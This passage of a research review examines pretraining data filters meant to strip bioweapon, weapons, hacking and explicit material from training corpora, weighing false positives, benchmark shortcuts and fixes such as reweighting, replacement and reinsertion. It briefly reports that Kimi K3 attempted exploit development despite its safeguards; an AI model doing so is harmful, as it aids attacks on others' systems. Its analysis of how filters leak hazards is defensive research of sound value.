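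O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical pages about COVID, such as those on the pandemic's economic and social effects, were a common source of false alarms. Their labelling instructions probably contributed. A classifier that has learned to lean towards removing technical writing on COVID may give any page that mentions Omicron a score slightly above zero, which is enough to cross a threshold of 0.0105. A filter meant for virology could therefore weaken a model's knowledge of sport, trade and schooling in 2020 and 2021.

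Translation exercises may have suffered for another reason. The researchers trained the classifier only on English, so they suspect its scores for other languages are unreliable. Most of the removed Stack Exchange documents they looked at were also probably false alarms.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that "our filters likely have high false-positive rates", but they did not measure the rate on the real corpora because labelling enough documents would have taken too much work. The rate can't be estimated from the 12 samples, which represent each source equally, whereas the vast majority of the removed annealing documents were scientific papers or web pages. The typical removed document is therefore more like the hepatitis study than the basketball article, and patients, doctors and medical researchers are the people most likely to notice its absence.

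Some removed documents may also have been only partly about the filter's target. Rathi and Radford point out that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. This filter removed an entire long document if even one chunk scored high.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed text as a precaution, but they published the filtering code and the unfiltered corpora. Somebody could in principle rerun the filter and audit the result, as Dodge and colleagues audited C4. The audit could count removals by disease or medical specialty to show which benchmarks a filtered model should be tested on.

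### Anthropic's measure of the cost

Chen and colleagues first compared several filters for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that needed the least compute counted how often a document used names from a list of dangerous agents and similar items. Another looked at pairs of neighbouring words. A third compared how well two language models predicted a document, one ordinary and one trained on weapons text. If the second model predicted it much better, the document probably resembled weapons text. The two most accurate filters were a small language model trained on labelled examples and a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag.

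Chen and colleagues used the small model alone as their filter. Its F1 score, 0.94, was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.96, and running the larger model over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. Adding the list of names to catch more documents brought no consistent improvement, and a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made the results worse.

To express the cost and benefit on one scale, they calculated a relative score for every multiple-choice test:

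relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

On the weapons questions, the score is (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25), or 0.67, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. In raw accuracy, that is about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

The 33% figure is also imprecise. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that margin is one standard error, the reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. Small errors change the percentage this much because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance.

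Prose and code needed a different formula, because Chen and colleagues tested them by perplexity, where lower is better:

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the score would be 0.95. On a multiple-choice test, a score of 0.95 would mean the model had lost a twentieth of its advantage over guessing. Both results can be plotted on the same axis, but matching scores don't mean that the two losses are the same size.

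Chen and colleagues then varied the threshold. When the filter was too aggressive, it mainly hurt chemistry and biology, which they tested with questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects. Prose, code and the wider set of MMLU questions held up. Mathematics improved at some thresholds and worsened at others, which looks like noise. At the threshold they chose, 0.939, none of the harmless abilities dropped significantly, meaning any loss was too small to distinguish from random variation.

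The choice of test may have made this result look better than it should. To make labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the model without the usual refusals answered weapons questions from WMDP, the wider benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. They later tested the trained models on questions from the same two benchmarks. A classifier that does well on these documents can tell MMLU science from WMDP science, but it could be much worse at classifying a hospital's infection-control guide or a chemical plant's safety manual, and no test in the experiment would detect what the model lost as a result.

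Chen and colleagues also read some of the documents their filter had flagged and found that these did contain the weapons information they wanted to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' sample, by contrast, included articles on Crohn's disease and basketball. The thresholds may account for much of the difference, since Chen and colleagues removed only documents with high scores. But they do not report how many documents they read or what share of the corpus they removed, so their filter's precision is as uncertain as that of O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

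The two experiments suggest that a filter does little harm to a model's other abilities partly because it is mild. Anthropic's filter left two thirds of the measured weapons knowledge in place. A developer who wants to remove nearly all of it has to lower the threshold, and Anthropic's results indicate that most of the resulting harm would be to the model's abilities in chemistry and biology.

### Security text and Kimi K3.1 Pro

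Evidence on computer security comes from a much larger and newer model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, which the company made by training its earlier model, Kimi K3, a great deal more. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the behavior that succeeds is strengthened.

According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up its further training. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general mid-training data (mid-training is also called annealing) and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both for the version it would release and kept the general coding tasks.

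Moonshot then tested the released model and a checkpoint trained with the security data left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. The checkpoint with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

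Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training would have raised the score by 57.5 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker who has the weights can also make more than three attempts.

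The effect was probably so small for two reasons. Moonshot built the model on K3, so the removal apparently didn't affect what K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. The second reason would apply even to a model trained from scratch. Writing an exploit requires understanding how programs use memory and how to debug them, which a model can learn from ordinary code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise facts that appear in only a few documents, and hacking depends much less on such facts than virology does.

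Moonshot wants to avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it states that K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard, the model does not need a low score, and removing a sixth of the gain may be enough.

How much the removal reduced the model's usefulness to defenders is unknown. The only security test in Maier's summary measures skill at attack. Moonshot reports better general coding, with a score of 61.2% on one of its own benchmarks against 55.95% for K3, but a model with far more training should beat its predecessor even if the removal did some damage. It would be more useful to compare the model with the checkpoint that kept the security data, on tasks such as repairing a flaw without breaking the program or reviewing old code for weaknesses.

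Government testing has a similar gap, since it too has measured attack skills. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Evaluators also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which helps explain why a developer of open-weight models would turn to filtering the training data.

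The missing measurement matters because Moonshot's case for open weights rests partly on defence. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Inspecting software means finding its flaws, which is also the first step in attacking it. If the released model can still help an understaffed hospital check its systems, it can probably also help someone break into them.

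### Does filtering really cost nothing?

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the training documents with little effect on most benchmarks. In a summary of their work, they write that this surprised them, and that they came to think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

A model can still learn common knowledge after filtering because web corpora repeat it many times. For example, thousands of pages explain how cells divide without using any blocklist terms. Rare knowledge is more likely to be lost. If only a few hundred pages describe an unusual liver infection, most of them probably use technical terms from the blocklist, and the filter could remove nearly all of them.

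The benchmarks in the study would probably miss such a loss. Three of them test physical common sense, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation. The fourth is MMLU. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues report MMLU's biology questions separately from the rest, which is better than a single average. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, and the remaining biology questions are at high-school and college level. The measure of harmless knowledge therefore omits a doctor's knowledge of viruses, which is the harmless knowledge closest to what the filter targets.

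MMLU's questions on medicine count, but only as part of a group of 53 subjects that also includes law, history and philosophy. If a model lost 20 points in one of those subjects and nothing in the others, the average would fall by less than 0.4 points. The results vary by much more than that for other reasons. On the last-word test, the filtered models scored between 47% and 54%, against 47% for the unfiltered model. Removing virology is unlikely to make a model seven points better at following a story, so differences of a few points between these models are weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

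The models also had little expertise to lose. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and it scored 45% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The model Chen and colleagues used, which they call medium-sized, scored 33.7% on the weapons questions, so it too had little advanced knowledge. A frontier model that can help a specialist has more to lose. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models are better at relearning a harmless subject from the text that remains after filtering, so the loss could grow or shrink with size.

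Models can also score above chance on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, well above both the 25% expected from guessing and the 33.7% that Anthropic's unfiltered model scored on its weapons questions. The correct answer is often longer because question writers take care to make it precise. When the researchers showed three capable models only the answer options, the models still chose correctly 50–55% of the time. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the test.

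O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported results for the other 868 questions separately. They also ran a version without a list of options, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own and counted the most probable as its choice. For the milder of their two main filters, Chen and colleagues' formula gives very different results depending on the version.

| Version of WMDP-Bio | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Relative score |
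|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 0.58 |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 0.66 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 0.49 |
| Each answer scored on its own | 36.3% | 26.8% | 0.16 |

The filtered model seems to keep more than half of its advantage over guessing on the full test, but it keeps about a sixth when it can't compare the options. Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain its lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained both models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, each gained only about two points on the 868 questions.

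Shortcuts thus make a filter look less effective on a test of the knowledge it targets and less damaging on a test of harmless knowledge. Suppose a biology test has 100 four-option questions, and a model can guess 30 of the answers from the options. It knows the answers to 28 of the other 70 and guesses blindly on the rest, so it scores about 68.5. A filter then removes half of its knowledge, leaving 14 known answers, and its score falls to 58. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the model has kept 76% of its ability, although it has kept only half of its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for shortcuts in WMDP-Bio, but they measured harmless biology with MMLU's ordinary multiple-choice questions.

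## Reweighting the text that remains

Reweighting, the simplest way to compensate for a filter, gives more influence to the remaining text that most resembles what was removed. A developer either increases the loss weight on chosen documents, so that the model learns more from them, or shows them to the model more often. The developer doesn't have to find new text or decide which removed documents were safe. The clearest documented case comes from image generation, where OpenAI used reweighting in 2022 to correct a bias that its safety filters had introduced.

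### The case of DALL-E 2

To keep DALL-E 2 from drawing sexual and violent images, OpenAI removed such images from a training set of several hundred million captioned pictures. It checked the effect by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered pictures and one on the filtered ones. The filtered model drew less explicit material. But it drew almost only men when the prompt was "a ceo", while the unfiltered model had drawn some women, though fewer than men.

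The company suspected two causes. The training set may have contained more sexualised pictures of women than of men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The filter may also have wrongly flagged harmless pictures of women. Because the filters used only the images, the captions provided a separate check. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

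To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered sets, and had it estimate which set each image came from. An image that survived the filter belongs to both sets, so the classifier can't be certain about it. It can learn only which sorts of image have become rarer. The company then gave each surviving image this weight:

*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*)

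If the classifier puts the chance that an image came from the unfiltered set at 80%, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The company continued training the filtered model with each image's loss multiplied by its weight.

On the prompts that had revealed the bias, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered one. When OpenAI recounted caption words using the image weights, "woman" was 1% less frequent than before filtering and "man" was 1% more frequent. Most of the other words it checked also moved closer to their original frequencies.

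The word counts are evidence only about the weights, since they don't depend on training a model. The company gives no figures for the model itself, only a comparison on prompts it already knew to be biased. It also doesn't report whether the reweighted model produced more explicit images. The correction was meant only to match the unfiltered model, which already produced too few images of female executives.

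### Why the weights work

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the unfiltered set made up of images of kind *x*, let *k*(*x*) be the fraction of those images that the filter keeps, and let *K* be the fraction it keeps overall. The share of *x* in the filtered set is then

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *k*(*x*) / *K*

The right weight turns *q*(*x*) back into *p*(*x*), so

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) = *K* / *k*(*x*)

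Since *K* is the same for every image, the weight is proportional to 1/*k*(*x*). Images that survive the filter half as often as others need twice the weight.

The classifier provides this ratio without anyone having to measure *k*(*x*). An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from both sets gives *x* a probability of *p*/(*p* + *q*) of being unfiltered and *q*/(*p* + *q*) of being filtered. Dividing the first by the second gives *p*/*q*.

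OpenAI adapted the method from *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019), which tested it on a set of celebrity portraits that was 90% female. Choi and colleagues estimated the weights by comparing this set with a balanced one, then trained an image generator on both. A classifier labeled 52 of 100 generated faces as female and 48 as male. A developer correcting for a safety filter can't also train on the set it wants to imitate, because that set contains the hazardous material, so the correction has to come from the weights alone.

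The same arithmetic applies to text. Suppose a filter removes 40% of the documents in a dialect and 5% of everything else, roughly as the C4 word list did with African American English and white-aligned English. To restore the dialect's original share of the corpus, each of its remaining documents needs 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, times the weight of any other document.

| Invented example | Dialect documents | Other documents | Dialect share |
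|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| After filtering | 6,000 | 940,500 | 0.63% |
| After weighting the dialect by 1.58 | 6,000, counting as 9,500 | 940,500 | 1% |

Reweighting restores the dialect's original share of the training data, but it doesn't recover the 4,000 removed documents. How well it works depends on how closely the 6,000 remaining documents resemble them. If the filter mostly removed the documents with the dialect's most distinctive features, giving the rest extra weight would make the dialect more common in training without bringing those features back.

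### What no weight can restore

If *k*(*x*) is zero, no documents of that kind are left to weight. Choi and colleagues state that their method assumes the biased set and the reference set have the same support, meaning that anything that can occur in one can also occur in the other. Filtering with the C4 word list violates this assumption because it deletes every page containing a listed word. A developer could give more weight to the surviving pages about gay marriage, but no surviving page uses a listed slur in a reclaimed sense or quotes one in a court report.

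If *k*(*x*) is merely small, a few documents have to stand in for many. Statisticians usually measure the cost by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give an average with the same amount of noise:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

When all the weights are equal, this is just the number of documents. In the dialect example, reweighting barely reduces the effective size, from 946,500 documents to about 944,500. If the filter had removed 99% of the dialect, only 100 dialect documents would remain, and each would need a weight of 95. Restoring the dialect to 1% of the corpus would then reduce the effective size of the whole corpus from 940,600 to about 490,000. The formula is only a rough guide to training a language model, which doesn't simply average its documents. Still, the model would have just 100 documents to learn the dialect from, and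 it might well memorise them.

Choi and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem. Their method balanced men and women, but they expected the faces to vary less in other features because the generator learned the rarer group from fewer pictures. For DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, OpenAI loosened the filters themselves, which keeps more of the original images.

### When the weights favour the hazard

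Filters like these either always keep or always remove a given image, so *k*(*x*) is either 0 or 1 for any single image. Reweighting works only on groups that contain both removed and surviving images, and the classifier determines how fine those groups are. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier. It was a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. OpenAI wanted it to detect broad categories affected by the filter without confidently predicting whether the filter had removed a particular image.

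A classifier that reproduced the filter exactly would give every surviving image the same weight, because each was certain to survive, and so reweighting would change nothing. The risk comes from a classifier that can detect nudity but cannot reproduce all the filter's decisions. It would give the highest weights to the surviving images that most resemble the removed ones, including explicit images that the filter missed. With a biology filter, the same method would give extra weight in training to the hazardous papers that the filter missed.

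An audit of another image filter gives an idea of how large such weights could be. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied CLIP filtering, a quality filter that keeps an image only if CLIP judges that its caption matches it well. The researchers applied it to CommonPool, a public collection of captioned web images from which the developers had already tried to remove sexual content. In a sample of captions from websites classed as unsuitable for work, 211 sexually explicit ones had escaped that earlier step. Only 11 of these (5%) passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of all images. If a developer tried to correct for the CLIP filter with a classifier that recognised explicit captions, each of the 11 would get nearly six times the average weight.

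The audit also found losses that a developer would want to correct. Hong and colleagues ran face-recognition software on a sample and found about 11,000 images with a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these images male than female before CLIP filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Giving the remaining images labelled female about 1.15 times the weight of those labelled male would restore the original imbalance, though the labels contain errors. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than those with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, well above the average, and the languages with the next-highest pass rates were mostly Western European.

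A weight of 1.15 that depends only on gender is harmless, but a weight of six on explicit images may not be. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing an image generator unsafe pictures more often. They trained the same generator on sets of about eight million pictures with different shares of unsafe ones. To reach the two highest shares, they repeated the same 96,000 unsafe pictures about four and nine times on average, which is much like giving them weights of four and nine. They then tested each model on 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which were designed to elicit unsafe images.

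| Unsafe share of training images | Generated images judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The increase came entirely from the adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe whatever the model had trained on. The share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of only one million, the rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Careless reweighting is therefore risky, because it raises the share even though the number stays the same. Even in the set that was supposed to be free of unsafe pictures, 1% of the pictures were flagged by at least two of three other classifiers. A weight of four would raise the share of those pictures to almost 4%.

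When the researchers filtered more strictly, removing every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, they lost another 14.7% of the set, and the model still produced unsafe images for 13.6% of prompts. They suspect that the model combines elements of harmless pictures into unsafe ones. A developer who filters more strictly to make reweighting safer would therefore discard many more images for a modest gain.

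Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering. But they measured realism, agreement with the prompt and human preference. They did not measure who appears in the pictures, which the DALL-E 2 filters had skewed. Choi and colleagues warn that FID, one of the measures used, can favour models trained with little or no correction for bias.

Further training, even on safe data, can also weaken a filter's protection. After Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model on a small set of safe, attractive pictures, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. OpenAI applied its weights through this kind of further training, so a developer who copies the method should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

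### Reweighting in text corpora

No published study seems to have reweighted a text corpus to offset a safety filter, even though Stranisci and Hardmeier, among others, have shown that such filters make some groups rarer in the remaining text. Researchers who reweight text mostly do so to raise scores on general benchmarks.

The best known method is DoReMi, from Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*. It divides a corpus into domains, such as Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers, and trains a small reference model on the ordinary mixture. A second small model, the proxy, then trains while the method keeps raising the weight of the domains where the proxy is furthest behind the reference. Formally, the proxy's parameters *θ* and the domain weights *α* solve

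min over *θ*, max over *α*, of Σ *α*ᵢ (proxy loss on domain *i* − reference loss on domain *i*)

The average weights from this run set the mixture for a much larger model.

On the Pile, a corpus with 22 domains, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, from 10.7% to 0.5%, so it is clearly unsuited to restoring medical text. Yet an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture predicted all 22 domains, including the medical papers, better than a model trained on the original mixture. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model needs few examples of the easiest and hardest domains, and that learning from the others carries over. A subject's share of the corpus is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle it, and restoring the old share may be the wrong goal. However, better prediction doesn't guarantee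 that the model knows as many medical facts, and Xie and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

A developer could adapt DoReMi by using a model trained on unfiltered text as the reference. The method would then give more weight to domains where filtering had made the proxy model worse than the reference. The gap would probably be largest on the hazardous subject itself, so the developer would have to exclude that subject and those closest to it from the calculation. Xie and colleagues also warn that, when domains are narrow, the method can put all the weight on a few of the worst examples.

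Xie and colleagues trained the proxy with weighted losses, as DALL-E 2 was trained, but applied the weights to the final model by showing it the favoured domains more often. When both had a billion parameters, the final model beat a model trained on the ordinary mixture on 19 of the 22 domains, and the proxy beat it on none. The researchers suspect that the weighted losses made the proxy worse, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

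Wettig, Lo and colleagues come closest to repairing a filter's damage in *Organize the Web* (2025). They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, and trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures to predict which mixture would do best on two benchmarks. They then combined the chosen mixture with FineWeb-Edu, the filter for educational pages. Average accuracy on nine tests was 51.6% with no quality filter, 54.2% with the filter alone and 56.2% with both. On a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the filter alone lowered the score from 57.5% to 56.0%, and adding the mixture raised it to 62.5%. This test was one of the two benchmarks they used to choose the mixture, so some of the gain comes from tuning to it.

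They also didn't have to repeat documents, because they needed only 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens available. They could increase a domain's share up to 6.5 times and still find enough distinct pages. A developer with a similar surplus could restore the dialect in the earlier example by drawing more of its surviving documents, without repeating any.

However, Wettig and colleagues changed which pages passed the quality filter as well as the weights. They applied the filter separately within each domain, taking the best pages until they had enough. This in effect lowered the threshold for the domains they wanted more of, and let in some pages that the ordinary filter would have rejected. That is harmless for a quality filter, but lowering a hazard filter's threshold for virology would let in some of the text it was meant to remove.

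Their work also suggests that topic weights alone can repair little. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 12.1 to 14.7. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the filter's mixture of topics and formats and chose pages at random within it, perplexity rose to 12.9, about 30% of the full increase. Most of the increase therefore came from which pages the filter chose within each category, and restoring the original mixture of topics and formats would not change that choice.

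For the same reason, a stable balance of topics doesn't show that a filter is harmless. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that its filters barely changed this balance, but a filter could leave the share of health pages intact and still remove most of those written in a dialect. *CuraWeb*'s developers reweighted the corpus after filtering, in favour of subjects such as health and science, to improve performance. *ToReMi* (2025), which adjusts topic weights during training, cites the biases of fixed filters as a weakness of ordinary data selection.

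### Balancing the filter's own examples

A developer can also reweight the filter's own training examples so that it makes fewer mistakes. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tried this with a classifier that screens prompts for image generators. They had a language model translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties, including AAE and Indian English. When they trained the classifier on standard English alone, its false-alarm rates on the other varieties differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

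When the other varieties made up 0.5% of the training prompts, the gap was 5.2 points. Showing the classifier each variety equally often reduced it to 3.0, but the results varied so much over ten training runs that this improvement could easily be chance. There were also only about 20 prompts to repeat, a shortage that limits any reweighting of rare text, and balancing would be impossible with none. Adding examples worked far better. Raising the other varieties' share to 1%, or roughly 40 prompts, reduced the gap to about 0.1 points even without balancing.

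Kim and colleagues probably set the classifier an easy task. Its harmful and harmless prompts came from two different collections, and with 1% of them in the other varieties, it classified almost all of them correctly. Real web pages are harder to separate, and machine translation is a poor substitute for writing by people who speak the dialect. But even if a pretraining filter needed a hundred times as many examples, collecting 4,000 labelled pages in a dialect would cost a developer much less than training a large model again.

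## Replacing removed documents and putting some back

Reweighting changes how much a model learns from the documents a filter kept. To teach the model anything those documents lack, a developer has to change what is in the corpus. The four ways to do this carry different risks.

The simplest way to compensate for removed documents is repetition, in which the developer repeats some of the surviving documents until the corpus is back to its planned size. In replacement, the developer fills the gap with other harmless documents, often from the same field. In reinsertion, the developer reviews the removed documents again and puts back those that pass. The developer can also loosen the filter's threshold so that it removes less.

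In the earlier invented corpus of a million documents, a filter removed 4,900 of the 5,000 hazardous documents and 19,900 harmless ones, including half of the 30,000 on microbiology and medicine. Suppose a second review of the removed documents clears 90% of the harmless ones and 1% of the hazardous ones. Suppose also that a looser threshold would catch 90% of the hazardous documents in the corpus and flag 0.5% of the harmless ones, with three quarters of those flagged in microbiology and medicine.

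| Invented example | Harmless microbiology and medicine | Hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| After filtering | 15,100 | 100 |
| After repetition | 15,100, a few seen twice | 100, a few seen twice |
| After replacement | 30,000, half of them new | 100, plus any among the new ones |
| After reinsertion | 28,500 | 149 |
| With a looser threshold instead | 26,300 | 500 |

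Reinsertion beats the looser threshold on both counts here because the second review adds information that the first filter didn't have. A looser threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing another. If the second review made the same mistakes as the first filter, the advantage would disappear.

Repeating the remaining documents doesn't restore what the filter removed, but it does little harm to training. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of their pretraining documents, so they had to show the model each remaining document about 1.09 times on average. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites earlier work which found that the returns from repeating data start to diminish only after about four passes. Repetition is therefore most useful as a baseline for judging the other three methods.

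Replacement can restore a model's general competence in a field without anyone having to decide which removed documents were safe. But the new documents usually have to pass the same filter. If a blocklist removes nearly every page about a rare liver infection, it will also reject nearly every new page about it, and the developer will just add more of the kind of medical writing that had already survived.

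Putting documents back is the natural fix when a filter has removed them by mistake. It can't help with dual-use text, because an accurate reviewer would refuse to restore it. A looser threshold restores some dual-use text, along with its hazards.

### Four filter combinations in *Deep Ignorance*

The best evidence on these operations comes from the five models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with different combinations of their two filter stages, a blocklist and a classifier. In each training phase (pretraining and annealing), they either removed every document the blocklist flagged or kept some of those documents based on the classifier's output.

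| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answer likelihood | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
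| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The multiple-choice column covers only the 868 questions without shortcuts. Guessing gives about 25% on both forms. The general average combines MMLU with the three tests of common sense and reading.

All four filters brought the likelihood score down to roughly the level of guessing, and the differences are too small to rank the filters. With 1,076 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gap between 24.4% and 26.8% could easily be due to chance. The order of those two models is reversed on the multiple-choice form. So there is little sign that the milder annealing filter let hazardous knowledge back in.

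The model trained with the milder filter has a higher general average than the unfiltered model, 57.9% against 56.1%, but most of this difference is probably noise. Nearly all of it comes from the last-word test, without which the averages are 59.2% and 59.0%. O'Brien and colleagues also report a second last-word score for the unfiltered model, from a separate experiment, of 51.9% instead of 47.1%. Using that score would raise the unfiltered model's general average to about 57.2%.

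MMLU is more informative. Using the blocklist alone lowered the model's score by 1.7 points, and the milder annealing filter recovered 1.6 of them. This filter kept nearly half of the annealing documents that the blocklist had flagged, because the classifier cleared them. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the rest with other documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Because the milder filter combined reinsertion with replacement, the MMLU score doesn't show how much each contributed.

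This was a sensible choice of replacement. Because the blocklist had flagged these documents, they contained the technical vocabulary that ordinary replacements would lack.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since written that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology undid most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He considers the choice of replacement important but easy to overlook. The MMLU scores are consistent with his account, but there seems to be no published experiment that tests it by keeping the filter fixed and varying only the replacement.

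The two models whose pretraining documents also went through the classifier provide a partial check. This second review put harmless documents back into the pretraining corpus, but MMLU did not improve. The score stayed at 43.2% with the strict annealing filter and fell from 44.8% to 43.9% with the mild one. Replacing removed documents may be what helped during annealing, or scientific text may matter more late in training. The results could also be due to chance, since each combination was trained only once.

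A proper test would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models from the end of pretraining, so another team could anneal one copy with repeated general text, one with extra harmless biology and one with documents from the second review. A full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, and annealing accounts for one eleventh of the tokens, so each copy would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour, that is less than $6,000.

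### How much a second review can let through

Reviewing flagged documents a second time is easier than filtering the whole corpus because hazardous documents are much more common among the flagged ones. About 11% of the web pages that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged were ones it was meant to catch, compared with perhaps 1% of the whole corpus. There are also few enough flagged documents for a developer to spend more computation on each. But a second review can fail even with a more capable reviewer, as Chen and colleagues' did.

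Even a small error rate matters when a second review covers millions of documents. If the review mistakenly cleared 1% of the roughly 3.9 million targets that the blocklist removed, 39,000 hazardous documents would return to the corpus. The blocklist caught 98% of targets in testing. If it did as well on the web, it missed about 80,000, and the review's mistakes would increase the number left in the corpus by about half.

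At the corpus's average of 1,200 tokens per document, those 39,000 documents contain nearly 48 million tokens. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much damage that would do. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model matched an unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens of target text, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had not done so after 300 million. Both groups added the text in concentrated form after pretraining, and it would probably teach the model less if it were scattered among 500 billion other tokens.

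Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. A developer who uses the same second review for a much larger model should therefore test for that ability again.

### Can harmless neighbours teach the hazard?

Even with a perfect second review, a model might learn unsafe abilities from the harmless documents that were approved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises this possibility for filtered training data and cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from facts scattered across their training data. Replacement and reinsertion make this more likely because they deliberately add text closely related to what the filter is meant to remove.

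The most careful evidence comes from protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, much as other language models learn from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models after removing viral proteins from the data. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

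In models with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the wide one by 0.161. The wide filter removed 42 times as much data but had only 1.6 times the effect. Neither filter measurably harmed predictions for non-viral proteins. Removing only some families of viruses made the model worse mainly at those families and left it about as good at the rest.

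This pattern is encouraging for reinsertion. If a model's ability with one family depends mostly on data from that family, a developer can put back data on harmless related families without restoring much of the ability the filter was meant to remove. The pattern also suggests that an overly wide filter does most of its extra damage to the model's ability with those related families.

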